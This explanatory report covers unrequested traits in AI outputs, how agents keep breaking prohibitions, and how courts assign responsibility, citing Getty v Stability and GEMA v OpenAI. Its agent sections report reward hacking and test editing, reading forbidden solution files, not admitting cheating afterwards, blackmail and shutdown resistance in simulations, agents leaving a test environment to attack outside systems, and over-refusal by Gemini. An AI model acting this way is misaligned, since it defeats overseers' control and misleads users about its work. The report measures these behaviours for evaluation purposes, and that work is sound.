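The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children, and 25 of the 152 results showed white men in beads and African-style prints. Only one picture in the whole experiment, of a healer, showed a Black figure caring for a white child. The model could therefore draw such a scene, but hardly any user would have obtained one. This failure resembles the tied features in Rodriguez and colleagues' data, where a model could draw blue shapes and circles but could not separate the two on request.

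Alenichev told NPR, which produced the report, that this wasn't a rigorous study. The counts combine many prompt wordings, with no rate for neutral prompts to compare them with, so they can't show how much difference the counter-prompts made.

The same version of Midjourney also added an elephant, a default trait, to a picture for the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024, *The elephant in the room*).

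Reference pictures sometimes get a model to produce what a written prompt could not, as they did with clocks. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant African men on a fashion runway and got people in tattered clothes. After he supplied about 40 photographs, some of which he had edited, it produced the well-dressed older models he wanted.

The evidence on newer models mostly concerns defaults. At a panel in February 2026, Alenichev said that a complex prompt had eventually produced the reversed medical scene, but that further versions drifted back towards a white doctor and Black children. The account on redasadki.me gives no rates or model version, so it can't show whether Midjourney's current model still fails.

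*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found opposite gender defaults in two commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew men in fewer than 15% of pictures for each of four neutral prompts, while GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men overall. With GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced almost only men, but "someone" produced mostly women. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts would get a misleading base rate. The comparison does not show how well either model would follow an explicit request for a man or a woman.

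Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race. GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. An average over the remaining pictures therefore compares the two models on different sets of prompts, and a model could appear less biased only because it refused the requests most likely to reveal a stereotype.

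### Copyrighted characters that nobody named

A prompt as general as "videogame, plumber" can produce Nintendo's Mario. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with 50 well-known characters. The image model Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when it gave a 60-word description without the name. Five keywords that often appeared beside the character's name in captions from the LAION dataset worked almost as well as the description.

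These prompts differ in how specific they are. A sixty-word description of a moustached man in a red cap and blue overalls is close to a request for Mario, so his presence in the image is at least partly an elicited trait. The two-word prompt fits many other plumbers, so Mario is a default there. The 48% therefore doesn't measure how often people get a famous character by accident.

He and colleagues also tested two ways for a deployer to prevent this. A language model rewrote the prompt to make the character more generic, and a negative prompt subtracted the effect of unwanted words. The table shows how many of the 50 characters still appeared, averaged over three runs.

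| Negative prompt | User's prompt: the character's name | The same prompt after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten related keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The general phrase "copyrighted character" didn't help, so the deployer has to work out which character to exclude. Rewriting sometimes failed because the new text kept the character's typical features. One rewritten prompt for Mario still included a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. The combined method didn't make the pictures less faithful to general requests, such as one for a cartoon mouse.

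All the figures in the table come from prompts in which the user named the character, so they measure how well a deployer can override a request, not how well a user can avoid an unwanted character. The closest evidence on the latter comes from the long descriptions without names, where adding the character's name to the negative prompt more than halved the number of characters that appeared. This implies a persistence ratio below 0.5. The study did not test an ordinary written instruction such as "make sure he doesn't look like Mario".

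The detector, GPT-4V, was right 82.5% of the time. If it were as likely to report an absent character as to miss one that was present, it would report characters in about nine of every 50 pictures that contained none. With the strongest method, it reported them in only 4.3 of 50. It therefore probably misses characters more often than it reports absent ones, and the true counts may be higher than those in the table.

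DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named a character but let through some that described one. The video model VideoFusion produced characters too, and it added watermarks that nobody had requested. Stable Diffusion also learned to add watermarks from stock photographs. These results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often the image products of late 2026 draw such characters.

### Traits added by the company's own adjustments

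Image models can add unrequested traits that don't come from their training pictures. In February 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for historical figures with images of people of implausible ethnicities, including Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Training on photographs of real German soldiers from that war would have made a model more likely to draw them as white.

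Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. "Tuned" could mean training, hidden instructions or both. Users' screenshots show that the trait appeared, but not how often it did so or how often an explicit request removed it.

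The same kind of adjustment can also correct a stereotype. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E drew people with a range of skin tones for the occupations they tested, and they attributed this to OpenAI's safeguards. An instruction to vary people's appearance may suit a request for a software developer but make an image of a German soldier in 1943 historically inaccurate.

Evaluators can identify which layer of a system adds unrequested content if they can see the text that finally reaches the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026) used 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to examine the automatic prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The rewriting added far more cultural detail to prompts about non-Western and non-English-speaking settings than to those about the United States, and it often used the same few stereotypes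 whatever the topic.

Baumann then gave the original and rewritten prompts to image models that had no rewriting step of their own. The comparison showed that the rewriting itself caused stereotypes in the pictures. Users typically can't turn the rewriting off.

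## AI agents that continue prohibited conduct

AI agents can also persist in prohibited actions. For example, a coding agent told to repair a program until it passes automated tests might edit the tests, even though the programmer forbade it. Evaluators can measure how often this happens with the same four versions of the prompt that they would use for dashes or elephants.

An image model told not to draw an elephant can still deliver a living room, but a coding agent told not to edit the tests may be unable to pass them any other way, so obeying the prohibition can mean failing the task. Each step of a long task is also another chance to break the rule, and the harm may happen before anyone checks the result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file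 that another team was still using.

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work as intended.

### How the risk grows with the number of steps

The formula for the chance of seeing a trait at least once in *n* independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to the steps of a task. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 steps it is 87%. To keep the risk for a 50-step task down to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

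In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Suppose 2% of tasks offer a tempting shortcut, and the agent has a 50% chance of breaking the rule at each step of those tasks and no chance in the rest. The average chance per step is still 1%, but only about 2% of 50-step tasks will include a violation.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested agents on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over all the models, agents cheated on 33% of tasks when they could submit their work once, and on 38% when they could submit it up to ten times with feedback after each failure. If each attempt had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, the rate over ten attempts would have been 98%. Whether an agent cheated evidently depended much more on the model and the task than on the number of attempts.

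One violation can also lead to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, while others saw an empty record. When all of them then received a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

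A violation rate per step overstates the risk when violations cluster in a few tasks, and understates it when evaluators measured it on fresh agents that had not yet seen anyone cheat. It is safer to report the share of whole runs that contain a violation, along with how long the runs were.

### Coding agents with the answers within reach

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) give the clearest comparison of agents with and without a prohibition. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and added an "admin" folder containing each task's official solution and tests. Software recorded every time an agent opened or changed these files, so detection did not depend on anyone's judgement.

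Five agents attempted each task once with no added instruction and once with each of four prohibitions. The vaguest told the agent that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that it should avoid using it. The next mentioned an information leak, the third forbade access to files with solutions or tests, and the last named the admin folder and forbade reading it. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the files.

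| Model | No prohibition | Vulnerability | Information leak | Solution and test files | Admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

When the admin folder is banned, the persistence ratio is zero for three of the models, 0.10 for GLM-5.2 and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each zero comes from fewer than 90 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

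The vaguest prohibition is the most realistic, because people who give an agent a task seldom know which shortcuts are open to it. Under this prohibition, four of the models' rates fell to roughly half their base rates. Gemini's rate rose, but the small difference could be chance. The prohibition also tells the agent that a vulnerability may exist. A mention condition, which gives the same information without the ban, would help show whether the information led Gemini to look for one.

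The rates in the first column measure default conduct rather than disobedience. Roth and colleagues say that a note marks the folder as off limits, but the note they print only describes the folder's contents. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and it offered to redo the task without it.

Some of the remaining violations depended on how the agent interpreted the scope of the ban. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the instruction forbade reading the files in the admin folder, and questioned whether it also forbade running them. It had already run two of them. Claude Opus had interpreted the ban on the urllib library just as narrowly.

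The timing of violations is more evidence against a constant risk per step. In the runs with the vaguest prohibition, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of the run. With a constant 1% risk per step over 50 steps, only about 30% would come that early. Agents probably find the folder when they look through the available files at the start of their work. Agents also cheated more often on harder tasks.

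### Tasks that agents cannot pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, the prohibition conflicts directly with the goal. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might imply that a function should return 2, while the test requires 3. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, so every pass counts as cheating.

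On one set of short programming problems, the researchers compared four prompts, all containing the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals. The loosest also asked the agent to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if a test was faulty, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of tasks with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%.

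On SWE-bench, a set of multi-file repairs to real software, switching from a loose prompt to a strict one had much less effect, reducing GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. An evaluator who had tested only the short problems would have concluded that users could easily prevent GPT-5 from cheating. Because every prompt banned editing tests, these results include no base rate from which to calculate suppression.

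Not all the cheating broke the ban on editing tests. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This method left the tests unedited, and the loosest prompt had asked the agent to pass them all. To measure persistence, an evaluator would have to count only the actions that each prompt prohibited.

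Agents also cheated less when they were allowed to give up. In the main experiments, they had to keep submitting work after each failure. When they could instead flag the task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether to offer this option, and can also make the test files read-only, which prevented edits without reducing the agents' performance on ordinary tasks.

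Newer models still cheat. Roth and colleagues ran *ImpossibleBench* on four of their five models, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On another cheating benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 used the admin folder more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A persistence rate therefore describes only the action and setting tested, and a model that rarely cheats in one way may often cheat in another.

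### Harmful conduct in simulated situations

Other studies test more serious conduct, such as resisting shutdown. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations of agents working for fictional companies, some agents resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use private information as leverage made such conduct less common but did not eliminate it.

The opposed prompts in Hoscilowicz's study of Qwen3 models had a much larger effect, though on written answers rather than actions. When the prompt ended by forbidding deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour, such behaviour still appeared in 2.82% to 9.86% of answers from the four versions trained to follow instructions or to reason. It appeared in 23.53% and 25.35% of answers from the two base models, which had no such training. Much of a prohibition's effect seems to come from training in following instructions.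 Small differences between these rates mean little, since 2.82% and 4.23% are two and three answers out of 71.

Each of those models wrote a single reply to a described scenario. A model that writes that it would accept being shut down might behave differently when it has tools and is halfway through a task.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, wrote the 900 tasks in ControlBench, a benchmark for AI agents published in May 2026. Each task combines a goal with a safety condition, such as a restriction or an order to stop. The researchers gave the tasks to GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer. The agent continued the forbidden conduct in 63% of tasks. Adding publicly available safety instructions for OpenClaw agents reduced this to 58%, and an automated system for selecting the agent's skills reduced it to 59%.

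Results varied by subject. When tasks involved gathering information about internal systems, the agent went ahead 93% of the time without the additions and at least 90% of the time with either one. Li, Feng and Sun report that agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal by other means.

The 63% rate was measured under a prohibition. The paper calls this setting a baseline, but it lacks only the extra safeguards, and every task still contains a safety condition. The benchmark has no version without these conditions for comparison, so their effect is unknown.

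The researchers also built the tasks to be difficult. They generated candidate tasks with techniques for getting around safety training, then selected those with a clear conflict between the goal and the condition. An agent could fail by continuing to plan or giving useful advice, without taking any forbidden action. The 63% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would ignore a restriction that a user added in good faith to a harmless request.

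### Differences between models in late 2026

The most current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

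Gray Swan describes the scenarios as "ordinary tasks" and mentions no explicit prohibition. It keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't check whether any contain one. Faisal writes that the test counts crossing a boundary as cheating, but a boundary can be implied. The rates are best treated as a measure of how often agents cheat when nobody has clearly told them not to. Agents differ greatly on this measure, but it can't show which of them would stop if told to.

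An agent's base rate may not predict how it responds to a warning. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar base rates, at 44.9% and 47.7%. With a warning about an information leak, GLM's rate was 5.7% and Gemini's was 52.3%. A user choosing between two agents with the same Gray Swan score would need to know how each responds to a ban.

Small differences in the ranking are also unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for an error of that size to explain.

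### Detecting violations

Roth and colleagues could detect cheating with a simple program because they had planted the shortcut themselves. For other violations, evaluators often ask a language model to read a record of the agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on their short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software repairs.

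As with other detectors, evaluators need to check the monitor's accuracy separately in each condition. If agents cheat in less obvious ways after a prohibition, the monitor will miss more violations in that condition, and the prohibition will look more effective than it was.

Asking an agent whether it broke the rules is not a reliable way to find out. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute examined tests in which agents had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model it analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

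AISI counts an action as cheating if it was outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly forbade it. Its rates therefore combine default and persistent conduct. Separating the two would require labelling each violation by whether the rules explicitly forbade it.

### Why an agent breaks a rule

Evaluators can accurately measure how often an agent continues prohibited conduct without knowing why it does so. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it, or recognised the situation as an artificial test. It may also have learned a tendency in training that the instruction is too weak to overcome. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of the test at a time.

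| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | The original wording and one that defines its terms | The clearer wording removes most violations |
| Forgotten context | A prohibition given only at the start and one repeated just before the opportunity | The reminder removes violations that had become more common as the task went on |
| Recognised test | The same opportunity in an artificial setting and a realistic one | The rate changes although the instruction does not |
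| Learned tendency | Two copies of a model, one of them trained without the suspected reward | The copy trained without the reward breaks the rule less often |

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested the first explanation. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. The agent used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", without forbidding the engine, and the agent used it in only one of ten games and lost the other nine.

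Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. The result suggests that the agent counted the tools at hand as part of its ability. No version prohibited using the engine, so the experiment concerns default conduct, but evaluators could test a prohibition the same way.

In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that finding the right wording afterwards does little to help users, who need to know before they start that an agent will do what they mean. A misunderstanding makes it less plausible that the agent knowingly broke a rule, but it doesn't make the agent any safer to use.

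Misunderstanding may also explain some of AISI's results, since models often described their cheating as allowed. It is a weaker explanation when the agent's reasoning mentions the rule. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their reasoning, so those agents can't have forgotten the instructions either.

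Forgetting is also unlikely to explain most of the violations in Roth and colleagues' experiment, because so many came early in the run. It could still matter in tasks that last for hours, particularly if the software shortens the agent's record of earlier messages. Evaluators testing this should compare the reminder with an unrelated message of the same length, in case any interruption changes the agent's behaviour.

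Recognising a test could raise or lower the rate, since an agent might take more care because it is being evaluated, or less because nothing seems to be at stake. Changing the setting can also change the task's difficulty or how easy the shortcut is to find, so evaluators have to keep both the same.

Agents' actions in a test can affect real systems, whether or not the agents recognise that they are being tested. AISI once misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

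There is some evidence that models learn a tendency toward prohibited conduct during training. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training have a substantial influence. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misconduct. Neither finding identifies the cause of a particular violation. Outsiders also can't compare copies of a model trained with and without the reward suspected of causing the violation unless they have access to the training process.

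## How courts and contracts have assigned responsibility for outputs

Legal responsibility for a trait depends on which law applies, and different laws require different facts, so finding the layer that produced the trait doesn't settle who is responsible. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on AI outputs, and each held the company behind the model responsible even though someone else had written the prompts. Users had not asked for the offending content in the first case, while the prompts in the second asked for it by name.

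### Watermarks that nobody requested

Getty Images licenses photographs to publishers and businesses. The copies on its websites carry a grey watermark reading Getty Images or iStock, and paying customers receive a clean version. Some versions of Stable Diffusion, the image model of the British company Stability AI, added imitations of these watermarks to new pictures. The expert witnesses agreed that they did so because the training pictures contained the watermarks.

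Getty sued Stability in England but dropped much of its case by the end of the trial in June 2025. It had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly copied pictures. Two claims remained: a trade mark claim over the watermarks and a claim that the model itself was an unlawful copy of Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided both in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

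Before the judge could consider who was responsible for the watermarks, Getty had to show that users had received images containing them. For each version of the model, it had to prove that somebody in the UK had probably generated at least one picture with a Getty Images watermark and one with an iStock watermark. Getty did not have to establish how often the watermarks appeared, because Stability did not argue that the number was too small to matter.

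### The dispute over "contrived" prompts

Getty's expert, Professor Farid, and its solicitors tried to produce watermarks with four kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| Caption copied from Getty's website | A long description of Barack Obama receiving the French president | No evidence that Stable Diffusion users do this |
| Caption reworded by ChatGPT | A similar description in other words | No evidence that users do this |
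| Imitation of Getty's caption style | An invented footballer celebrating a win, with the date and stadium | No evidence that users do this |
| Short prompt with a stock phrase | "Vector art spaceship" | Representative of real use |

Stability called the experiments contrived. Its own expert, Professor Brox, likened them to an adversarial attack, but not as a criticism. He considered them valid as "a proof of existence", which shows that some prompt can produce a watermark but not how often ordinary prompts do. Ms Varty, who chose or wrote many of the prompts for Getty, accepted that her only aim was to produce watermarks.

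Getty tried to show that people paste captions into image generators. It searched 470,000 prompts that customers had entered into its own AI image generator and found 690 that matched a Getty caption in five or more words, or about 15 per 10,000. Stability compared this with 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users, which contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase anybody might write. Getty's witness conceded that the two groups behave differently. A test prompt can therefore be realistic for one product and unrealistic for another, even if both products do the same job.

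The High Court judge accepted prompts containing "vector art" and "news photo" because real users had written those phrases. One user had asked for "vector art" and posted the resulting pictures, which were covered in iStock watermarks. Another had used "news photo" to get a picture of Donald Trump in jail, although from a version of the model that was not part of the case. Ms Varty had picked both phrases because she expected them to produce watermarks. The court therefore did not reject prompts merely because a litigant had designed them to cause a failure, but Getty also needed evidence that ordinary people write similar ones.

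In its main experiment, Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions of the model, with four pictures for each prompt, and found no watermarks. By the rule of three, about 0.3% of such prompts could still produce one. An article in evidence estimated that people made 2 million pictures a day through Stability's official channels, and 0.3% of that would be 6,000 watermarks a day. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were, and Brox accepted that Stability's probably understated it. The judge gave Stability's result little weight.

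### Different findings for different versions

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Had a UK user probably received a Getty Images watermark? | An iStock watermark? | Trade marks infringed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4, through Stability's own services | Yes | Yes | iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No evidence | Getty Images |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence | No evidence | None |

For version 1, Stability answered only for pictures made through its own services, because a university research group had published the downloadable model.

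Stability's internal messages help explain why the later versions produced watermarks less often. In July 2022, before the first release, an employee reported watermarks in roughly one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In March 2023, staff testing early versions of XL were still seeing them, and some thought the problem serious enough to delay the launch. The company worked on removing watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty later tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from XL and 1.6 and failed every time. Separate experiments produced one from XL and three from 1.6, but only with copied or reworded captions or a prompt that contained Getty's name.

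The watermarks almost disappeared after Stability changed the training pictures, and the judge inferred that the filtering had worked. There is no sign that users had changed their prompts, so the comparison also suggests that training caused the watermarks. However, the versions differed in other ways too, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

Stability held much better evidence, more than 243 million pictures that users had made on DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Its lawyers wrote that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be extremely expensive, and Getty did not pursue them. The judge held that Getty could have analysed or at least sampled the data, and could not now complain that this evidence was missing. Even a few thousand randomly chosen pictures from each version would have put a useful limit on the rate.

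### Who controlled the watermarks

Stability was liable only if it had itself used the trade marks, which legally requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act. The EU's Court of Justice had earlier held that Google does not use a trade mark when it lets advertisers bid on the mark as a search keyword, and that eBay does not use one when sellers display it in their listings. Stability argued that it had likewise only provided the technology. Its barrister submitted that the user is completely in control of the model, but accepted under questioning from the judge that this was an overstatement.

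Farid's evidence was that users control what they ask for, but not what the model learned or which filters the company applies. A model trained without images of dogs will never produce one, however often a user asks. Someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, but the user of an image model loses control over the output after pushing the button.

The High Court accepted this evidence. Stability had trained version 2 and its successors from scratch and chosen their training pictures and filters. On its own services, it also screened prompts and finished pictures. It had less control over pictures made by people who downloaded the model, because they could change its code and train it further, but it was still responsible for the weights they started with.

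Watermarks were a particularly weak example of user control, because both sides agreed that no user wants them. The judge accepted Getty's argument that Stability was "the only entity with any control in any meaningful sense" over their appearance.

This reasoning treats the watermark as a default trait. The judge made no finding on whether it also persisted when users tried to exclude it, but some users' comments in evidence described trying. One wrote that putting "watermark" or "text" in the negative prompt usually removed it. Another complained of still getting many watermarks with "watermark" in the negative prompt. A third, who had asked for a Japanese temple garden, still saw a ghostly stamp after entering "text" there. Nobody measured how often the method worked. If it had worked reliably, Stability could have argued that users could prevent watermarks, although few people would think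 to exclude one before seeing it.

Stability also argued that users who typed "news photo" were using the model outside its intended purpose, because its documentation describes true representations of people and events as out of scope. The judge replied that out-of-scope use is not misuse, and that even users who knew about the limit would see the watermark as a result of the model's training, for which they were not responsible.

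### Limits of the Getty ruling

The court might have reached a different conclusion about users who deliberately asked for a Getty watermark. The judge thought that consumers' views of who is responsible may depend on whether they sought the output. Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its trade marks, so the case did not test watermarks that users had asked for. At an earlier hearing, Getty's lawyers had accepted that when users prompt the model for child sexual abuse images, the users commit the offence, not Stability.

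The judge described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on a few example pictures, because each generated watermark looks different. A clear imitation can infringe a trade mark, but a blurred smudge probably won't. The legal test is whether the "average consumer", an imagined customer who is reasonably well informed and attentive, would see a commercial connection with Getty. A detector that counted every smudge would therefore overstate the number of possible infringements.

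Without a rate, the judge could not tell how many pictures resembled the examples. She refused Getty additional damages partly because she could not find that infringement was widespread.

In December 2025, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) allowed Getty to appeal against her copyright decision but refused Stability permission to appeal against her trade mark findings. She noted that Stability had by then retired all the model versions concerned. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the November 2026 hearing as Getty's attempt to have Stability found liable for copyright infringement. The appeal concerns whether a model that stores no photographs can be an "infringing copy" of them. The answer could affect many AI companies, but it won't determine who controls an individual output.

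### Lyrics that the prompt did request

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich after finding that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. Meese (2025), in *[DE] Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, gives an example of the kind of prompt GEMA used, a request to reproduce the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos".

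The court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the model contained the lyrics, and that storing them there and showing them to a user were both acts of reproduction. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT merely strings together likely words, so its answers vary.

The court held OpenAI liable for the outputs because OpenAI controlled the process. Control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but simple prompts like GEMA's did not do that.

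The lyrics were an elicited trait, since the prompts asked for them. If responsibility followed the request, OpenAI would not have been liable for showing them. It was liable because the user had contributed so little, giving only a title while the model supplied the words. This leaves many cases unsettled between a simple prompt and a provoked output, such as a user who pastes in the first verse and asks the model to continue, or one who tries fifty wordings to get past a refusal.

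The test prompts also had to prove different things in the two cases. Getty had to link its prompts to real users in the UK, and most of them failed for that reason. GEMA had to show that the model contained the lyrics and would output them in response to a simple request, so its own tests were enough. Brox's "proof of existence" was too weak for most of Getty's case but close to what GEMA needed.

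The two courts reached different results on whether a model can itself infringe copyright, but the facts differed. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, whereas the Munich court found that ChatGPT's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose how much it had used them and earned from them. Each breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling was not final when Meese wrote about it, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reported that OpenAI had indicated it would appeal.

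The EU's Court of Justice, which interprets the copyright rules that German courts apply, may issue a further decision. In November 2026, one of its Advocates General, who advise the judges before they rule, gave an opinion on Google's Gemini. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, the adviser suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, a sign that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The opinion is in line with the Munich ruling but does not bind the judges.

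### Terms that make the user responsible

Companies often use contracts to assign responsibility to users instead. DreamStudio's terms made users "solely responsible" for their prompts, the pictures they generated and the consequences of sharing them. The licence for downloading Stable Diffusion 2 similarly stated, "You are accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses."

In the same documents, Stability acknowledged that users could not fully control the output. In DreamStudio's terms, it declined to guarantee that the pictures would be suitable or appropriate. On its download page for version 2, it warned that the models mirror biases and misconceptions in their training data.

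A contract can allocate responsibility for an output without changing how the output was produced. The High Court found that a typical DreamStudio user would at least skim the terms before accepting them, but would probably not remember the details. The judge held that even if a user had read and remembered every word, the terms would not show that Stability had no control over the pictures.

A contract normally doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The developer behind a furniture retailer's design assistant might have terms that make the retailer responsible for every picture, and the retailer's terms might pass that responsibility to the customer. If a picture infringed a photographer's copyright, the photographer, who agreed to neither contract, could still sue whichever company the law held liable. The terms might then determine which of the companies bears the cost.

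### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, prevents manufacturers from using such contract terms to exclude their liability under it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

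The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. It would not cover Getty's trade mark claim or compensate a customer for an unwanted purchase. It also does not treat information itself as a product, so a claim over a chatbot's bad advice may be harder to bring than one over an agent that deletes somebody's files.

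Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and the Directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a warning that a use is out of scope if it should have expected people to use the product that way anyway.

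Control here concerns how long a manufacturer remains responsible for changes to its product, whereas in Getty's case the High Court considered who controlled a particular kind of output. A furniture maker usually loses control of a chair when it sells it, but a software manufacturer keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates. It can be liable if an update makes the product unsafe or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

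Some of the Directive's rules make defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The company can challenge the presumption. Compensation may be lower if the injured person was partly at fault.

### Where a persistence rate would count as evidence

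| Body of rules | Facts that matter | Value of a persistence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trade mark law, as in Getty's case | Whether users received the mark, how consumers would understand it, and who controlled its appearance | Some, on the question of control. The base rate is better evidence that users received the mark |
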